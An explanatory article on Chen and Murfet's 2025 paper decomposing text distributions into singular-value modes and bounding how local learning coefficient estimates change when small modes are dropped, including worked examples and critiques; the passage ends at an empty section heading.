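# Chen and Murfet on modes of sequence models and the learning coefficient

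## Before the paper: measuring the loss landscape, and an unexplained success (2023 to early 2025)

*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (April 2025) is a mathematical paper about language models by Zhongtian Chen of the University of Melbourne and Daniel Murfet of Timaeus, an AI safety research organisation. Chen and Murfet split a distribution over text into large and small patterns, which they call modes, and prove, under assumptions about the model, that a standard measurement on trained networks hardly changes when the small modes are missing from the data.

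That measurement estimates the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how freely a network's weights can move without making its predictions worse. A lower LLC means more freedom. Before 2025, researchers had estimated the LLC for small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and got sensible results. They had little theoretical reason to expect this, because the networks probably didn't meet one of the conditions of the theory behind the LLC.

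### Loss and volume

A language model takes a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its predictions depend on its weights w, the list of numbers that training adjusts. The loss L(w) is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that came next, so good predictions mean low loss. Averaging over the true distribution of text gives the population loss, which nobody can compute exactly, so it is estimated by L_n(w), the average over n samples. One can picture the loss as a landscape over the space of possible weights, with training as a walk downhill.

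In the textbook case, which statisticians call regular, the lowest point of a valley is a single setting of the weights, and the ground rises in every direction. In neural networks, many settings of the weights give the same predictions, so the valley floor can be flat in some directions and nearly flat in others. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian learning for models of this kind. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted the theory's central quantity to the neighbourhood of one setting of the weights.

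Take a local minimum w*, a point where the loss is no higher than anywhere else in a small ball around it. Allow some extra loss ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of the weights in the ball whose loss is below L(w*) + ε. As ε goes to zero this volume shrinks, and it does so at a rate of the form

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the LLC, a positive rational number. The multiplicity m is a positive integer, and c is a constant. When m = 1, halving the allowed extra loss divides the volume by 2^λ, so locating the weights takes about λ more bits. A regular model with d weights has λ = d/2, and a model with flat directions has a smaller λ.

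For example, with a single weight w and loss w², the loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. That interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. With loss w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. This loss is flatter near its minimum, so the interval shrinks more slowly as ε decreases.

With two weights and the loss (w₁w₂)², the loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the minima form a cross. The loss is below ε when |w₁w₂| < √ε. Inside the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, this region has area 4√ε + 2√ε(−log ε). The second term dominates for small ε, which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2. A regular model with two weights, such as one with loss w₁² + w₂², has λ = 1.

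| Loss | Volume at ε = 0.01 | Volume at ε = 0.0001 | Shrinks by a factor of | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.20 | 0.020 | 10 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 0.63 | 0.20 | 3.2 | 1/4 |
| w₁² + w₂² | 0.031 | 0.00031 | 100 | 1 |
| (w₁w₂)² | 1.32 | 0.22 | 5.9 | 1/2 |

The last loss has the same λ as w², but its low-loss region shrinks more slowly at these values of ε because of the logarithm. Steepness doesn't affect the exponent, so 100w² has the same LLC as w² even though its valley is much narrower. This is why Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, advise against thinking of the LLC as the breadth of a basin.

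### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can compute V(ε) for a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues instead move the weights about at random near w* and record how much the loss rises:

λ̂ = nβ [average loss of the samples − loss at w*].

The samples come from a distribution proportional to exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). The larger the inverse temperature β, the rarer high-loss weights are among the samples. The localisation strength γ pulls the samples towards w*. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), which also used the LLC, aims for a γ that lets the samples cover the whole minimum without reaching neighbouring minima.

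The simplest case shows why the formula returns λ. For the loss w², with w* = 0 and no pull, the samples follow a normal distribution with variance 1/(2nβ). Their average loss is therefore 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. The same calculation for w⁴ gives 1/4.

Lau and colleagues draw the samples using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with noise added. The sampler starts at w*. At each step it computes the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of text, moves the weights slightly downhill and slightly back towards w*, and adds Gaussian noise. Each step takes about as much computation as a training step, so the method scales to large networks.

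The estimates matched theory in deep linear networks of up to 100 million weights. These networks, which only multiply matrices together, are among the few models with known learning coefficients. Estimates for transformers can't be checked this way because their true coefficients are unknown. The pull towards w* also distorts the values. When γ is above zero, the estimate for the loss w² becomes nβ/(2nβ + γ), which is close to the true value of 1/2 only if γ is small compared with nβ. At the settings that Hoogland and colleagues later used for their main language model (nβ = 21.7, γ = 100), it would be 0.15. Lau and colleagues only conjecture that the localised estimate converges to the true LLC for suitable γ. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, do not claim that the values are accurate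 in transformers, but they expect the order to be right, so that a component with a higher estimate really has a higher coefficient.

The choice of inverse temperature also departed from theory. Watanabe had derived β = 1/log n, and Lau and colleagues adopted it. When n is large, this makes nβ large, which forces the sampler to take tiny steps and run for a long time. For convenience, Hoogland and colleagues replaced n with the batch size, which gives the 21.7 above for batches of 100. Researchers had hardly studied how changing the temperature affects the estimates.

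### What the measurement was for

Timaeus and its collaborators use the LLC in a research programme called developmental interpretability. Interpretability researchers try to work out what computation happens inside a trained network. Those who take the developmental approach follow that computation as it forms during training, hoping that the order in which structures appear will make them easier to find and understand. Wang and colleagues describe the larger goal as a correspondence between structure in the data, the geometry of the loss landscape, the course of training, and the computation the network ends up performing.

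*You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper by Simon Pepin Lehalleur, Jesse Hoogland and six colleagues, argues that this correspondence matters. Most methods for making AI systems behave as intended, they argue, work by changing the training data, for instance through fine-tuning on chosen examples or on human preferences. The data shapes the landscape, the landscape guides training, and training builds the internal structure that produces behaviour. Two networks can score equally well on the training data but compute their answers differently, so they can behave differently in new situations even when tests on familiar inputs don't distinguish them.

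Singular learning theory adds a reason to worry. In Bayesian learning from n samples, the evidence for a region around w* depends mainly on nL_n(w*) + λ log n, and the posterior favours the region with the lowest total. It therefore favours a simple solution with a somewhat higher loss over a complex, more accurate one until n/log n exceeds the gap in λ divided by the gap in loss. If the complex solution has an LLC higher by 10 and a loss lower by 0.01, the preference switches at about 9,100 samples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues ask the reader to suppose that the simple solution is a crude version of what the designers wanted. The argument applies to ordinary training only by analogy, because ordinary training is not Bayesian inference. They cite one experiment, on transformers that learn linear regression, in which training first approached a general solution with a lower estimated LLC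 and later moved to a memorised one with a higher estimate.

They also respond to the objection that trial and error has worked well so far and may continue to. They argue that early steam engines needed little theory either, until engineers raised the pressure so high that the engines killed people. This analogy supports having some theory of how networks generalise, but not this theory in particular.

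The data end of the chain was the least developed. Wang and colleagues had measured the LLC of single attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one token to another, on different kinds of text. Heads that continue repeated sequences had a higher LLC on computer code than on general text, and heads that store common phrases had a lower one. But "code" is a ready-made category of documents, and the programme had no general way to identify the patterns in a body of text.

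### Stages in a small transformer

Hoogland and colleagues produced the most substantial result for language. They trained a transformer with two layers of attention heads and about 3 million weights on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text, and estimated the LLC at checkpoints during training. They divided training into five stages by drawing a boundary wherever the LLC curve levelled off, then looked for changes in the model during those stages.

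| Training steps | Change in loss | Change in estimated LLC | What the model acquired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Bigrams: which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common sequences of three and four tokens; use of position |
| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Heads that attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing identified |

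An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. Together with the previous-token heads, it forms the induction circuit. For example, after the name "Dursley" has appeared once in a passage, a model with this circuit predicts the later tokens of the name much better the next time.

A separate test supports each entry in the last column. For bigrams, Hoogland and colleagues compared the model's predictions with counts from the training text, and at the end of the first stage the match was within 0.3 nats (the natural-log unit of information) of the best possible. They also set the position information to zero, which began to worsen the model's performance in the second stage. For the circuit, they scored where each head attended, and they compared the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th to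 see whether the model was using the longer context.

The first four stages appeared in all five training runs. A second experiment used a transformer of about 50,000 weights that learned linear regression. There, measures based on the curvature of the loss revealed only one of the four boundaries that the LLC had shown.

This is good evidence that the estimates follow something real in the network, but weaker evidence about what it is. Hoogland and colleagues call their finding suggestive and claim no causal link, and earlier research on the same architecture had told them what to look for. The position of the boundaries also depends on how much one smooths the curve. The LLC fell in the third stage, as it did much more sharply in the regression model. No existing theory of how networks develop had predicted this fall.

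### The missing minimum

The LLC is defined at a local minimum of the population loss. If w* is not a local minimum, some nearby weights have lower loss and the volume formula no longer applies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still introduces the coefficient as a property of a local minimum. Trained language models are unlikely to be at one, and a network whose loss is still dropping during training is even less likely to be. Wang and colleagues list this first among their limitations and add that there is no clear way to check the condition in practice.

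When w* is on a slope, the sampler should move downhill to points with lower loss than w*, making the estimate negative. Hoogland and colleagues saw negative estimates when γ was too small. With a larger γ, which pulls the sampler more strongly toward w*, the estimates were stable throughout training.

Some of that stability is easy to obtain and does not by itself show that the estimator is measuring an LLC. If the loss near w* were linear, with a gradient of length g, the formula would give −(nβg)²/γ. At the language-model settings this is −4.7 for g = 1 and only −0.05 for g = 0.1, and it approaches zero as γ grows. It is harder to explain why the estimates rose and fell in step with bigrams, longer sequences and the induction circuit.

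Lau and colleagues had found that in deep linear networks their estimates stayed accurate at weights reached by ordinary training, which need not be exact minima. This helps explain the estimates' success near a minimum, but not at the early checkpoints of a language model. In January 2025, *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* introduced an alternative measure that replaces the loss with the divergence between the outputs of the original and altered networks. Any network has zero divergence from itself, so every w* becomes a minimum and the pull is unnecessary. But this is the volume of a different set of weights, and it does not explain what the LLC estimates had been measuring.

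In an appendix, Hoogland and colleagues suggested that the procedure might give "the LLC of a different potential to the population loss", where a potential is a function used in place of the loss. The current weights would be at a critical point of this function, where its slope is zero. They left the question of what the function is to future work. Chen and Murfet proposed a candidate, the loss on a simplified version of the text distribution without its small modes.

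## April 2025: splitting text into modes

To define that simplified distribution, Chen and Murfet first define a pattern in text, starting from a table. For fixed lengths k and l, the table has a column for each context x, a string of k tokens, and a row for each continuation y, a string of l tokens. Each entry is q(y|x), the probability in the true distribution that y comes right after x. For the context "in order", the entry for "to" is close to 1.

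Multiplying the probabilities a language model gives to successive tokens gives the probability of a longer string, so l can be more than 1. Each pair of lengths has its own table and modes.

### From the table to modes

The table defines a linear map C, which sends a context to its list of probabilities and a mixture of contexts to the same mixture of their lists. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard tool of linear algebra, breaks such a map into a sum of simple pieces. Each piece α has a pattern over contexts v_α, a pattern over continuations u_α, and a size s_α, called its singular value. Chen and Murfet call each piece a mode. Together the modes give back the table exactly:

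q(y|x) = Σ_α s_α v̂_α(x) u_α(y).

Here v̂_α(x) is how strongly context x takes part in the mode, and u_α(y) is the weight of continuation y in it. Both can be negative. Each pattern has length 1, and the patterns of different modes are at right angles.

Lengths and angles depend on the choice of inner product. Chen and Murfet use the ordinary dot product for continuations and a weighted dot product for contexts, which gives context x a squared length of 1/q(x). The unit vector in the direction of x is then √q(x) times x, and C maps it to √q(x) times the column for x. The SVD of C with these inner products is therefore the ordinary SVD of the table with each column multiplied by the square root of its context's probability.

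This weighting makes frequent contexts count for more than they do in the plain table of conditional probabilities, but for less than in a table of joint probabilities q(xy), where each column is proportional to q(x) itself. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, describe the weighting as a way to stop frequent contexts from dominating, which is true in comparison with the joint table.

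The squared singular values are the eigenvalues of the matrix Σ_x q(x) q(·|x) q(·|x)ᵀ, where q(·|x) is the column for x. Their sum is Σ_x q(x) Σ_y q(y|x)², the probability that two continuations drawn independently after the same random context are identical. This probability is at most 1, so no singular value can exceed 1. The sum equals 1 only when every context determines its continuation.

In a simple example, there are two equally likely contexts and two possible continuations. The continuations have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 after the first context, and 0.2 and 0.8 after the second. The matrix has 0.34 on the diagonal and 0.16 off it, so its eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.18, and the singular values are about 0.707 and 0.424. The larger mode has the continuation pattern (1, 1)/√2 and is shared equally by both contexts. The smaller mode has the pattern (1, −1)/√2 and contrasts the two contexts,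 which contribute to it with opposite signs.

| Context | Continuation | Shared mode | Contrast mode | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | 0.5 | +0.3 | 0.8 |
| First | Second | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Second | First | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Second | Second | 0.5 | +0.3 | 0.8 |

Dropping the contrast leaves (0.5, 0.5) after both contexts. The truncated distribution still has the right overall frequencies but no longer distinguishes between the contexts.

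Chen and Murfet also write the decomposition in a form that resembles a mixture of probabilities, q(y|x) = Σ_α q(y|x, α) q(α), with q(α) = s_α². They call these terms propensities and warn that they have no clear meaning as probabilities outside the sum. In the example, the first and second continuations of the first context have propensities of 1.67 and −1.67 under the contrast mode. Since neither value can be a probability, a mode is not a hidden topic that a writer selects before choosing the next word.

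### Two kinds of bigram

Chen and Murfet argue that modes deserve to be called patterns by working out the modes of two idealised kinds of regularity. In an *absolute bigram* xy, only y comes after x, and y never comes after anything else. In a *collective bigram*, only y comes after each context in a set S, and y never comes after a context outside S.

Suppose three contexts a, b and c have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The continuation y always follows a, and z always follows b and c. Then ay is an absolute bigram, and the set {b, c} with z is a collective bigram. The matrix of squared singular values is diagonal, with entries 0.6 and 0.4, so each bigram has one mode, with singular values √0.6 ≈ 0.775 and √0.4 ≈ 0.632. The squares add up to 1, as they always do when every context determines its continuation.

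An absolute bigram has a singular value of √q(x), the square root of its probability, so one that makes up a millionth of the data has a singular value of 0.001.

For collective bigrams, the paper's Lemma 5.6 gives the singular value as √(q(y)|S|), where |S| is the number of contexts in the set. In the example this would be √0.8 instead of √0.4, and the squared singular values would add up to 1.4, which is impossible. The mistake is in how the proof applies the adjoint of C, which maps continuations back to contexts. The adjoint multiplies each context by its own probability, so it sends z to 0.3b + 0.1c. Applying C to this gives 0.4z, so the squared singular value is 0.4. The proof instead multiplies every context by q(z) = 0.4, which gives 0.4b + 0.4c and then 0.8z.

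The correct value is √q(y), however many contexts share the continuation. The lemma's value is much too large for patterns spread over many rare contexts. If a thousand contexts with a total probability of 0.001 share a continuation, the mode's singular value is about 0.03, while the lemma would give 1, the largest possible value. The formula for absolute bigrams is unaffected because |S| = 1 in that case.

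Real text mostly contains looser regularities. Gordon and colleagues analyse an example based on clusters they found in the small language model Pythia-14M. Three equally likely contexts all end in a full stop. A capitalised word always follows the first, a newline always follows the second, and either can follow the third. If both are equally likely after the third, one mode is shared by all three contexts and has singular value 0.707, while the other contrasts capitalised words with newlines and has singular value 0.577. The third context has no part in the contrast, even when one continuation is more likely after it, because the shared mode then weights the two continuations in exact proportion to their probabilities after that context.

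### Modes in the Pile

Chen and Murfet then looked for modes in the Pile, the text collection on which Hoogland and colleagues had trained their model. They split 15,000 to 25,000 documents into tokens with the Pythia models' tokeniser, which has about 50,000 tokens, and counted how often one string followed another. They discarded strings that occurred fewer than 5, 10 or 20 times, using higher thresholds for longer strings, and computed the 100 largest components of the resulting table.

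| k, l | Singular value | Its square | Main continuation | Some of the contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 33.89 | 1,149 | comma, then full stop | "Additionally", "Similarly", "370" |
| 2, 1 | 46.18 | 2,133 | "to" | "in response", "in order", "were subjected" |
| 2, 1 | 22.45 | 504 | closing bracket | "(ii", "(v", "ribose" |
| 3, 3 | 5.58 | 31 | ", and the" | ", bright field", "population is 383" |
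| 3, 3 | 5.05 | 26 | colon and two newlines | many |

The modes show recognisable patterns. The mode for "to" groups verbs and set phrases that require "to", and the mode for the closing bracket groups list numbering such as "(ii". Many contexts usually share the same top weight, while one continuation dominates, followed by a long tail of much smaller ones. Chen and Murfet regard these modes as slightly perturbed collective bigrams.

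The context weights support this reading. In the mode for "to", the top contexts each have a weight of 0.0216. A context's weight is its average continuation weight divided by the singular value, so 0.0216 is almost exactly the weight a context would have if "to" always followed it. Allowing for rounding, "to" followed each context in the table more than 99% of the time. The same calculation works for the comma mode, although that mode also includes the full stop.

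These singular values are far above the limit of 1 because Chen and Murfet decomposed the plain table, without multiplying the columns by √q(x). They acknowledge that they did not normalise the columns. A context that occurred ten times in the sample therefore counts as much as one that occurred ten thousand times. In a plain table, a continuation that always follows n contexts and no others has the singular value √n, and each context has the weight 1/√n. For "to", the weight is 0.0216, and 1/0.0216 is about 46.3. This is close to the singular value of 46.18, so the mode contains roughly 2,100 contexts.

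The experiment therefore measured how many different contexts share a continuation, while the definition measures how often the pattern occurs in text. The two measures can rank modes differently. In the example with contexts a, b and c, the plain table has singular values of 1 for y and √2 for z, so z comes first, but with the weighting y comes first. Since the cutoff removes the smallest modes, the weighting can change which pattern is removed. The Pile results are good evidence that SVD finds interpretable regularities in text, but they do not give the mode sizes that the theory uses.

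They also cover only very short contexts. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion possible contexts of two tokens and 125 trillion of three, and language models process contexts of thousands of tokens. *Structural Inference* (2025), which uses modes to interpret small language models, describes finding the complete set of modes for a complex distribution as intractable.

### Earlier methods and other decompositions

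Researchers decomposed text in this way long before transformers. In 2006 Genevieve Gorrell of Linköping University presented an algorithm that learns the SVD from one observed pair at a time, and demonstrated it on pairs of words and pairs of letters. The method needs little memory, which is useful because tables of language data quickly become too large to handle. Chen and Murfet also cite spectral methods for learning hidden Markov models, which describe a sequence through unobserved states, and a technique from statistical physics that simplifies a network of tensors by repeatedly discarding small singular values. To this earlier work they added a connection between such a decomposition and the loss landscape of a neural network.

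SVD needs a two-way table, but the probabilities of three-token strings form a three-way table, or tensor. One can turn it into a two-way table by using the first two tokens to predict the third, using the first to predict the last two, or pairing the middle token with the outer two. Each grouping has its own patterns, and no grouping is canonical for strings longer than two tokens. The Tucker decomposition, which Chen and Murfet discuss in an appendix, finds patterns for each group of positions and a core table that records how they combine. They suggest that pooling the patterns from several decompositions may be better, because transformers probably learn modes from more than one.

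A mode for three-token strings often seems to derive from a mode for shorter strings. For example, the mode for a colon and two newlines presumably derives largely from a mode for the newline alone. Chen and Murfet leave this hierarchy to future work. Until someone works it out, the number of modes in a body of text depends partly on how the analyst divides it into strings.

### The effective distribution

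To simplify a distribution, Chen and Murfet order the modes from largest to smallest and choose a cutoff χ. They point out that simply deleting the modes below the cutoff from the sum can leave negative entries, so the result may not be a set of probabilities. One could set those entries to zero and rescale the rest, but they consider this less well justified in theory.

In Definition 4.16, they instead consider every conditional distribution built from the context and continuation patterns above the cutoff, in any combination. The effective distribution q^(χ) is the one closest to the true distribution q, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average extra loss from predicting with the simplified distribution when the text comes from the true one.

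This definition works only if at least one such distribution exists. Chen and Murfet cite a result that there is never more than one closest distribution, but this doesn't guarantee that there is any. A direct calculation gives the condition. In a conditional distribution, the probabilities after every context add up to 1, so the kept context patterns must be able to combine into a function that equals 1 everywhere. Adding up the full decomposition over all continuations gives

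1 = Σ_α s_α v̂_α(x) [Σ_y u_α(y)].

Because the context patterns are at right angles, no other combination of them gives 1 everywhere, so any mode with a positive singular value that appears in the sum cannot be dropped. The effective distribution therefore exists only if the entries of every dropped continuation pattern add up to zero. This condition is also sufficient, because predicting the overall frequencies q(y) after every context is then a possible choice.

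The first example passes because the entries of the dropped pattern, (1, −1)/√2, sum to zero, and (0.5, 0.5) remains. The example with a, b and c fails. Its smaller mode has only z in its continuation pattern, with an entry of 1. Removing that mode leaves every entry after b and c at zero, so they have no prediction, and neither combining the remaining patterns nor rescaling can supply one.

Any absolute or collective bigram fails in the same way, so the paper's own idealised patterns cannot be dropped under its definition. Gordon and colleagues' example usually fails too. If the ambiguous context leads to a capitalised word with probability p, the contrast pattern is proportional to (1 − p, −p), and its entries sum to zero only when p is 1/2. At p = 0.8, deleting the contrast leaves entries of 0.24 for a capital and 0.06 for a newline after the newline context, a total of about 0.29. The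 total after the capital context is 1.18. In this example, rescaling would at least produce probabilities of 0.8 for a capital and 0.2 for a newline after every context.

Ordinary text is unlikely to meet the condition. In the Pile mode for "to", the main entry is 46.15 and the next two are −1.58 and −0.53 (the whole pattern has length 46.18). The remaining entries are tiny but would have to add up to about −44 for the total to be zero.

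A simple repair is to decompose the difference q(y|x) − q(y) instead of q(y|x). Every column of this table adds up to zero, so every continuation pattern does too, and the predictions after each context still add up to 1 when modes are dropped. With all the modes dropped, the prediction after any context is the overall frequency of each continuation. Each mode then adds a distinction between contexts. The example with a, b and c has a single mode, with singular value 0.693, and without it the prediction is 0.6 for y and 0.4 for z after all three contexts.

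This can still produce negative entries. Suppose c has its own continuation w instead of sharing z with b. The centred table then has two modes, with singular values of about 0.64 and 0.36. Keeping only the mode with the larger value gives −0.07 for y, 0.90 for z and 0.17 for w after b. A search for the closest genuine distribution is therefore still necessary, but it now always has at least one candidate, q(y).

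## April 2025: the theorem on learning coefficient estimates

Suppose the effective distribution q^(χ), which lacks the small modes, exists for some cutoff. One can then estimate the LLC of the same network at the same weights w* using text from either the true distribution q or q^(χ). Chen and Murfet's main theorem bounds the difference between the two estimates. If the network's loss and gradient are nearly the same on both kinds of text, the estimates are nearly the same too.

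### Two kinds of insensitivity

Let L(w) be the loss on q and L^(χ)(w) the loss on q^(χ). The two distributions give each context the same probability and differ only in the continuations. A model is *log-probability-insensitive* with constant B if L and L^(χ) differ by less than B. It is *gradient-insensitive* with constant A if the difference between their gradients has length less than A. Both conditions must hold at all the weights the sampler visits.

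The example with two equally likely contexts shows how the conditions differ. Each context's matching continuation follows it with probability 0.8, or 0.5 once the contrast mode is removed. The model has a single weight θ, the log-odds it assigns to the matching continuation, so it predicts 0.5 at θ = 0 and 0.8 at θ = log 4 ≈ 1.39. The losses with and without the contrast mode differ by 0.3θ, so they are equal at θ = 0, but their gradients differ by 0.3 at every θ.

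At θ = 0 the model has not learned the contrast, but it would start to learn it at the next training step. Gradient-insensitivity is about patterns that the model cannot learn by small changes to its weights. A model that always makes the same prediction after both contexts meets this condition exactly, and networks with several layers can come close. For example, if θ is the product of two weights u and v, the gradients differ by 0.3√(u² + v²), which is zero at u = v = 0 and only 0.004 when both weights are 0.01.

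### Reasons to expect insensitivity

Chen and Murfet summarise gradient-insensitivity as "can't learn" and give two reasons to expect it. First, a network can memorise only a limited number of absolute bigrams, so it should have no gradient towards those beyond its capacity. Second, following Rogers and McClelland's 2004 book *Semantic Cognition*, they suppose that fine distinctions are hard for a network to learn until it has learned coarse ones.

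The product uv supports the second reason, since its gradient towards the contrast stays small until one of the weights has grown. The first reason is weaker, because a full network may still have a nonzero gradient towards a rare pattern, cancelled by an opposite gradient towards keeping what it has already stored.

Chen and Murfet split the difference in loss into a part from the deleted modes and a part from the kept modes, which can also change because the effective distribution isn't exactly what deletion leaves behind. To bound the first part, they assume that every deleted mode is an absolute bigram. With a vocabulary of 65,000 tokens and one bit of entropy per token, they find that this part is small for next-token prediction once the context is longer than 33 tokens.

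Their calculation weights each bigram's log-probability by the square root of the bigram's probability. The correct weight is the probability itself, which is smaller and so helps their case. If the deleted bigrams make up 0.1% of the text and the model does no worse on them than a uniform guess among 50,000 tokens (a loss of 10.8), they contribute at most 0.011 to the loss.

The assumption is harder to repair, because the paper's definition cannot drop absolute bigrams. The kept modes are also a problem. The bound on their contribution is the distance between the effective distribution and plain deletion, multiplied by the size of the model's table of log-probabilities, which is at least 2,400 for 50,000 tokens. Keeping that bound below 0.01 would require a distance of about 0.000004 or less. The true contribution could be much smaller, but Chen and Murfet did not measure A or B in any network,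 and they offer only a plausibility argument.

### Two samplers with the same noise

The proof compares two SGLD chains that start at the same weights and receive the same random noise at every step. One uses gradients computed on text from q, and the other uses gradients computed on text from q^(χ). Theorem 7.3 bounds the distance Δ between the chains.

In a step of size ε, the difference between the two kinds of text can push the chains apart by at most (ε/2)nβA. Once they are apart, they also stand on different parts of the landscape, where the slopes may differ. This adds at most (ε/2)nβMΔ, where M, the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, is the most that the gradient can change per unit of distance. The pull towards w* reduces the distance by (ε/2)γΔ. Altogether,

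Δ_next ≤ Δ + (ε/2)[nβA − (γ − nβM)Δ].

If γ is larger than nβM, the pull is strong enough to stop the chains from separating further once they are far enough apart, and the distance between them never exceeds A/(γ/(nβ) − M). The step must also be small enough not to overshoot, and the paper's settings satisfy this condition.

Theorem 7.4 turns this distance into a difference between estimates. Let Q be the most that the loss can change per unit of distance. The gap between the chains then changes the average loss by at most Q times the distance. Evaluating the samples with L^(χ) instead of L changes it by up to B, and so does the switch for the loss at w*, which the estimator subtracts. Multiplying everything by nβ gives, for a constant step size,

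difference between the estimates < nβQA/(γ/(nβ) − M) + 2nβB.

The bound holds with high probability, apart from error terms that vanish as the batches and the dataset grow.

The theorem is a stability result for the estimator. Its proof works for any second distribution with the same contexts, as long as A and B are small. In the theorem, Chen and Murfet use the modes only to choose which distributions to compare. In particular, the proof doesn't show that a mode with a small singular value has a small effect on the loss or the gradient.

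Chen and Murfet also extend the theorem to several string lengths at once. One can split a transformer's loss into predictions of different lengths, each with its own cutoff, and the insensitivity constants then add up.

### The size of the bound

For recent experiments on Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion weights, they used nβ = 10, γ = 300 and chains of 100 steps. With these values, the theorem requires M < 30. They take Q = 10 because, in reported training runs of models with 7 and 70 billion weights, gradient lengths stayed below 10 apart from rare spikes. With M = 20, the bound is 10A + 20B.

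The estimated LLC of Hoogland and colleagues' small transformer rose by 8.6 while the model acquired induction heads. The bound would be 3 if A and B were both 0.1, but 30 if both were 1, which would be too large to be informative about a change of that size.

The value of Q is less certain than it looks, because the sampler leaves the path of training, and gradients measured during training may not be a good guide to gradients off that path. At γ = 300, noise and the pull toward the trained value would, on their own, eventually spread each weight around that value with a standard deviation of 0.06.

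### Is the landscape flat enough?

M is at least as large as the strongest curvature of the loss, which one can compute from the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The only figure Chen and Murfet found was about 150, for an image-recognition network with 270,000 weights. They suggest halving nβ and doubling γ, which would raise the limit on M from 30 to 120. The new limit is still too low, though it is the same order of magnitude as 150, and they concede that the condition would be unrealistic if M were orders of magnitude larger.

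A month later, Granziol (2025), in *HessFormer*, published curvature estimates for a DeepSeek model with 70 billion weights. They reached 21,000 on Wikipedia text and 24,000 on news, with negative values as low as −82,000. These figures are rough, because Granziol used only ten steps of an iterative method on a fraction of the data, and Granziol describes the large negative values as strange for a trained model. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, also found that the structure of Pythia-160M's Hessian was visible only for a limited range of step sizes in the calculation. But negative curvature counts towards M too, so the estimates for the 70-billion-weight model would have to be too large in magnitude by a factor of more than 2,000 to satisfy M < 30.

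The requirement is stricter than necessary because the proof assumes that all curvature drives the chains apart. Only downward curvature does, since the gradient brings the chains together where the loss curves upwards, as in a valley. If the region is convex, a proof that distinguishes upward from downward curvature needs downward curvature below 30 and upward curvature below roughly 4,000 at a step size of 0.0001, or 40,000 at 0.00001. Chen and Murfet used both step sizes.

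Downward curvature would then be the main obstacle, and it depends on the data. For Pythia-12B on the Pile, its training data, Granziol found that the negative values disappeared with a larger sample. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) reports that for Pythia-70M, both the largest curvature and the share of negative curvature increased with fewer samples. Sample size matters here because the theorem's M applies to gradients on the small batches that the sampler uses, not to the loss on all the text.

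Small batches cause a second problem for the proof, which requires each batch gradient to be close to the true one. In the one-weight example, random variation between two independent batches of 32 makes their gradients differ by about 0.11, and reducing this to 0.01 takes batches of about 4,000. Chen and Murfet call this a weakness of their treatment. They expect the errors to average out over many steps, which is the idea behind SGLD, but the proof doesn't use this averaging.

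### Agreement through a strong pull

Even where the condition on M holds, it restricts the estimates themselves. The pull lowers the estimate for any quadratic loss, as it does for w²: a direction with curvature h adds nβh/(2(nβh + γ)) instead of 1/2. The theorem requires γ to be larger than nβh in every direction, so each direction adds less than 1/4. (The version that keeps track of the sign avoids this restriction.)

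A strong pull can therefore make two estimates agree by making both of them small. In the one-weight example at θ = 0, with nβ = 10 and perfect sampling, the estimates are:

| γ | Data with the contrast | Data without the contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | −0.025 | 0.004 |
| 10 | −0.55 | 0.10 |

The true LLC without the contrast is 1/2. At γ = 300 the two estimates differ by only 0.03, but neither is informative. The weaker pull brings the second estimate closer to the true value and reveals the difference between the datasets.

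### A minimum for what the model has learned

Chen and Murfet draw two lessons from the theorem. The first is a possible explanation for why LLC estimates are sensible even at weights that are probably not a local minimum of the loss. They argue that if L^(χ) is the loss on the modes that the model has learned so far, w* is more likely to be a minimum of L^(χ) than of L. An estimate made with ordinary text would then be close to a genuine LLC estimate for the simplified text. They add that this does "not completely resolve" the puzzle.

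The model with θ = uv fits this reading well. At u = v = 0 it has not learned the contrast. This point is a minimum of the loss without the contrast, but not of the true loss, which falls when u and v increase together. Near this point, the loss without the contrast exceeds its minimum by (uv)²/8, which has an LLC of 1/2.

But this explanation doesn't account for sensible estimates at early checkpoints, where the loss is still falling steeply. If w* is a minimum of L^(χ) inside the region, the gradient of L^(χ) is zero there, so gradient-insensitivity means that the gradient of the true loss at w* has length less than A. The theorem with a small A therefore helps only where the true loss is already nearly level, as it is at u = v = 0.

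Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, is more cautious about such checkpoints. Away from a minimum, Cai treats the usual estimate as the response of the loss at a scale set by the pull, not as an LLC. An alternative estimator uses the variance of the sampled losses and needs no baseline at w*, but a slope still affects it. On a purely linear loss, the usual estimate is negative, and the alternative gives the same value with a positive sign.

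### Inverse temperature as resolution

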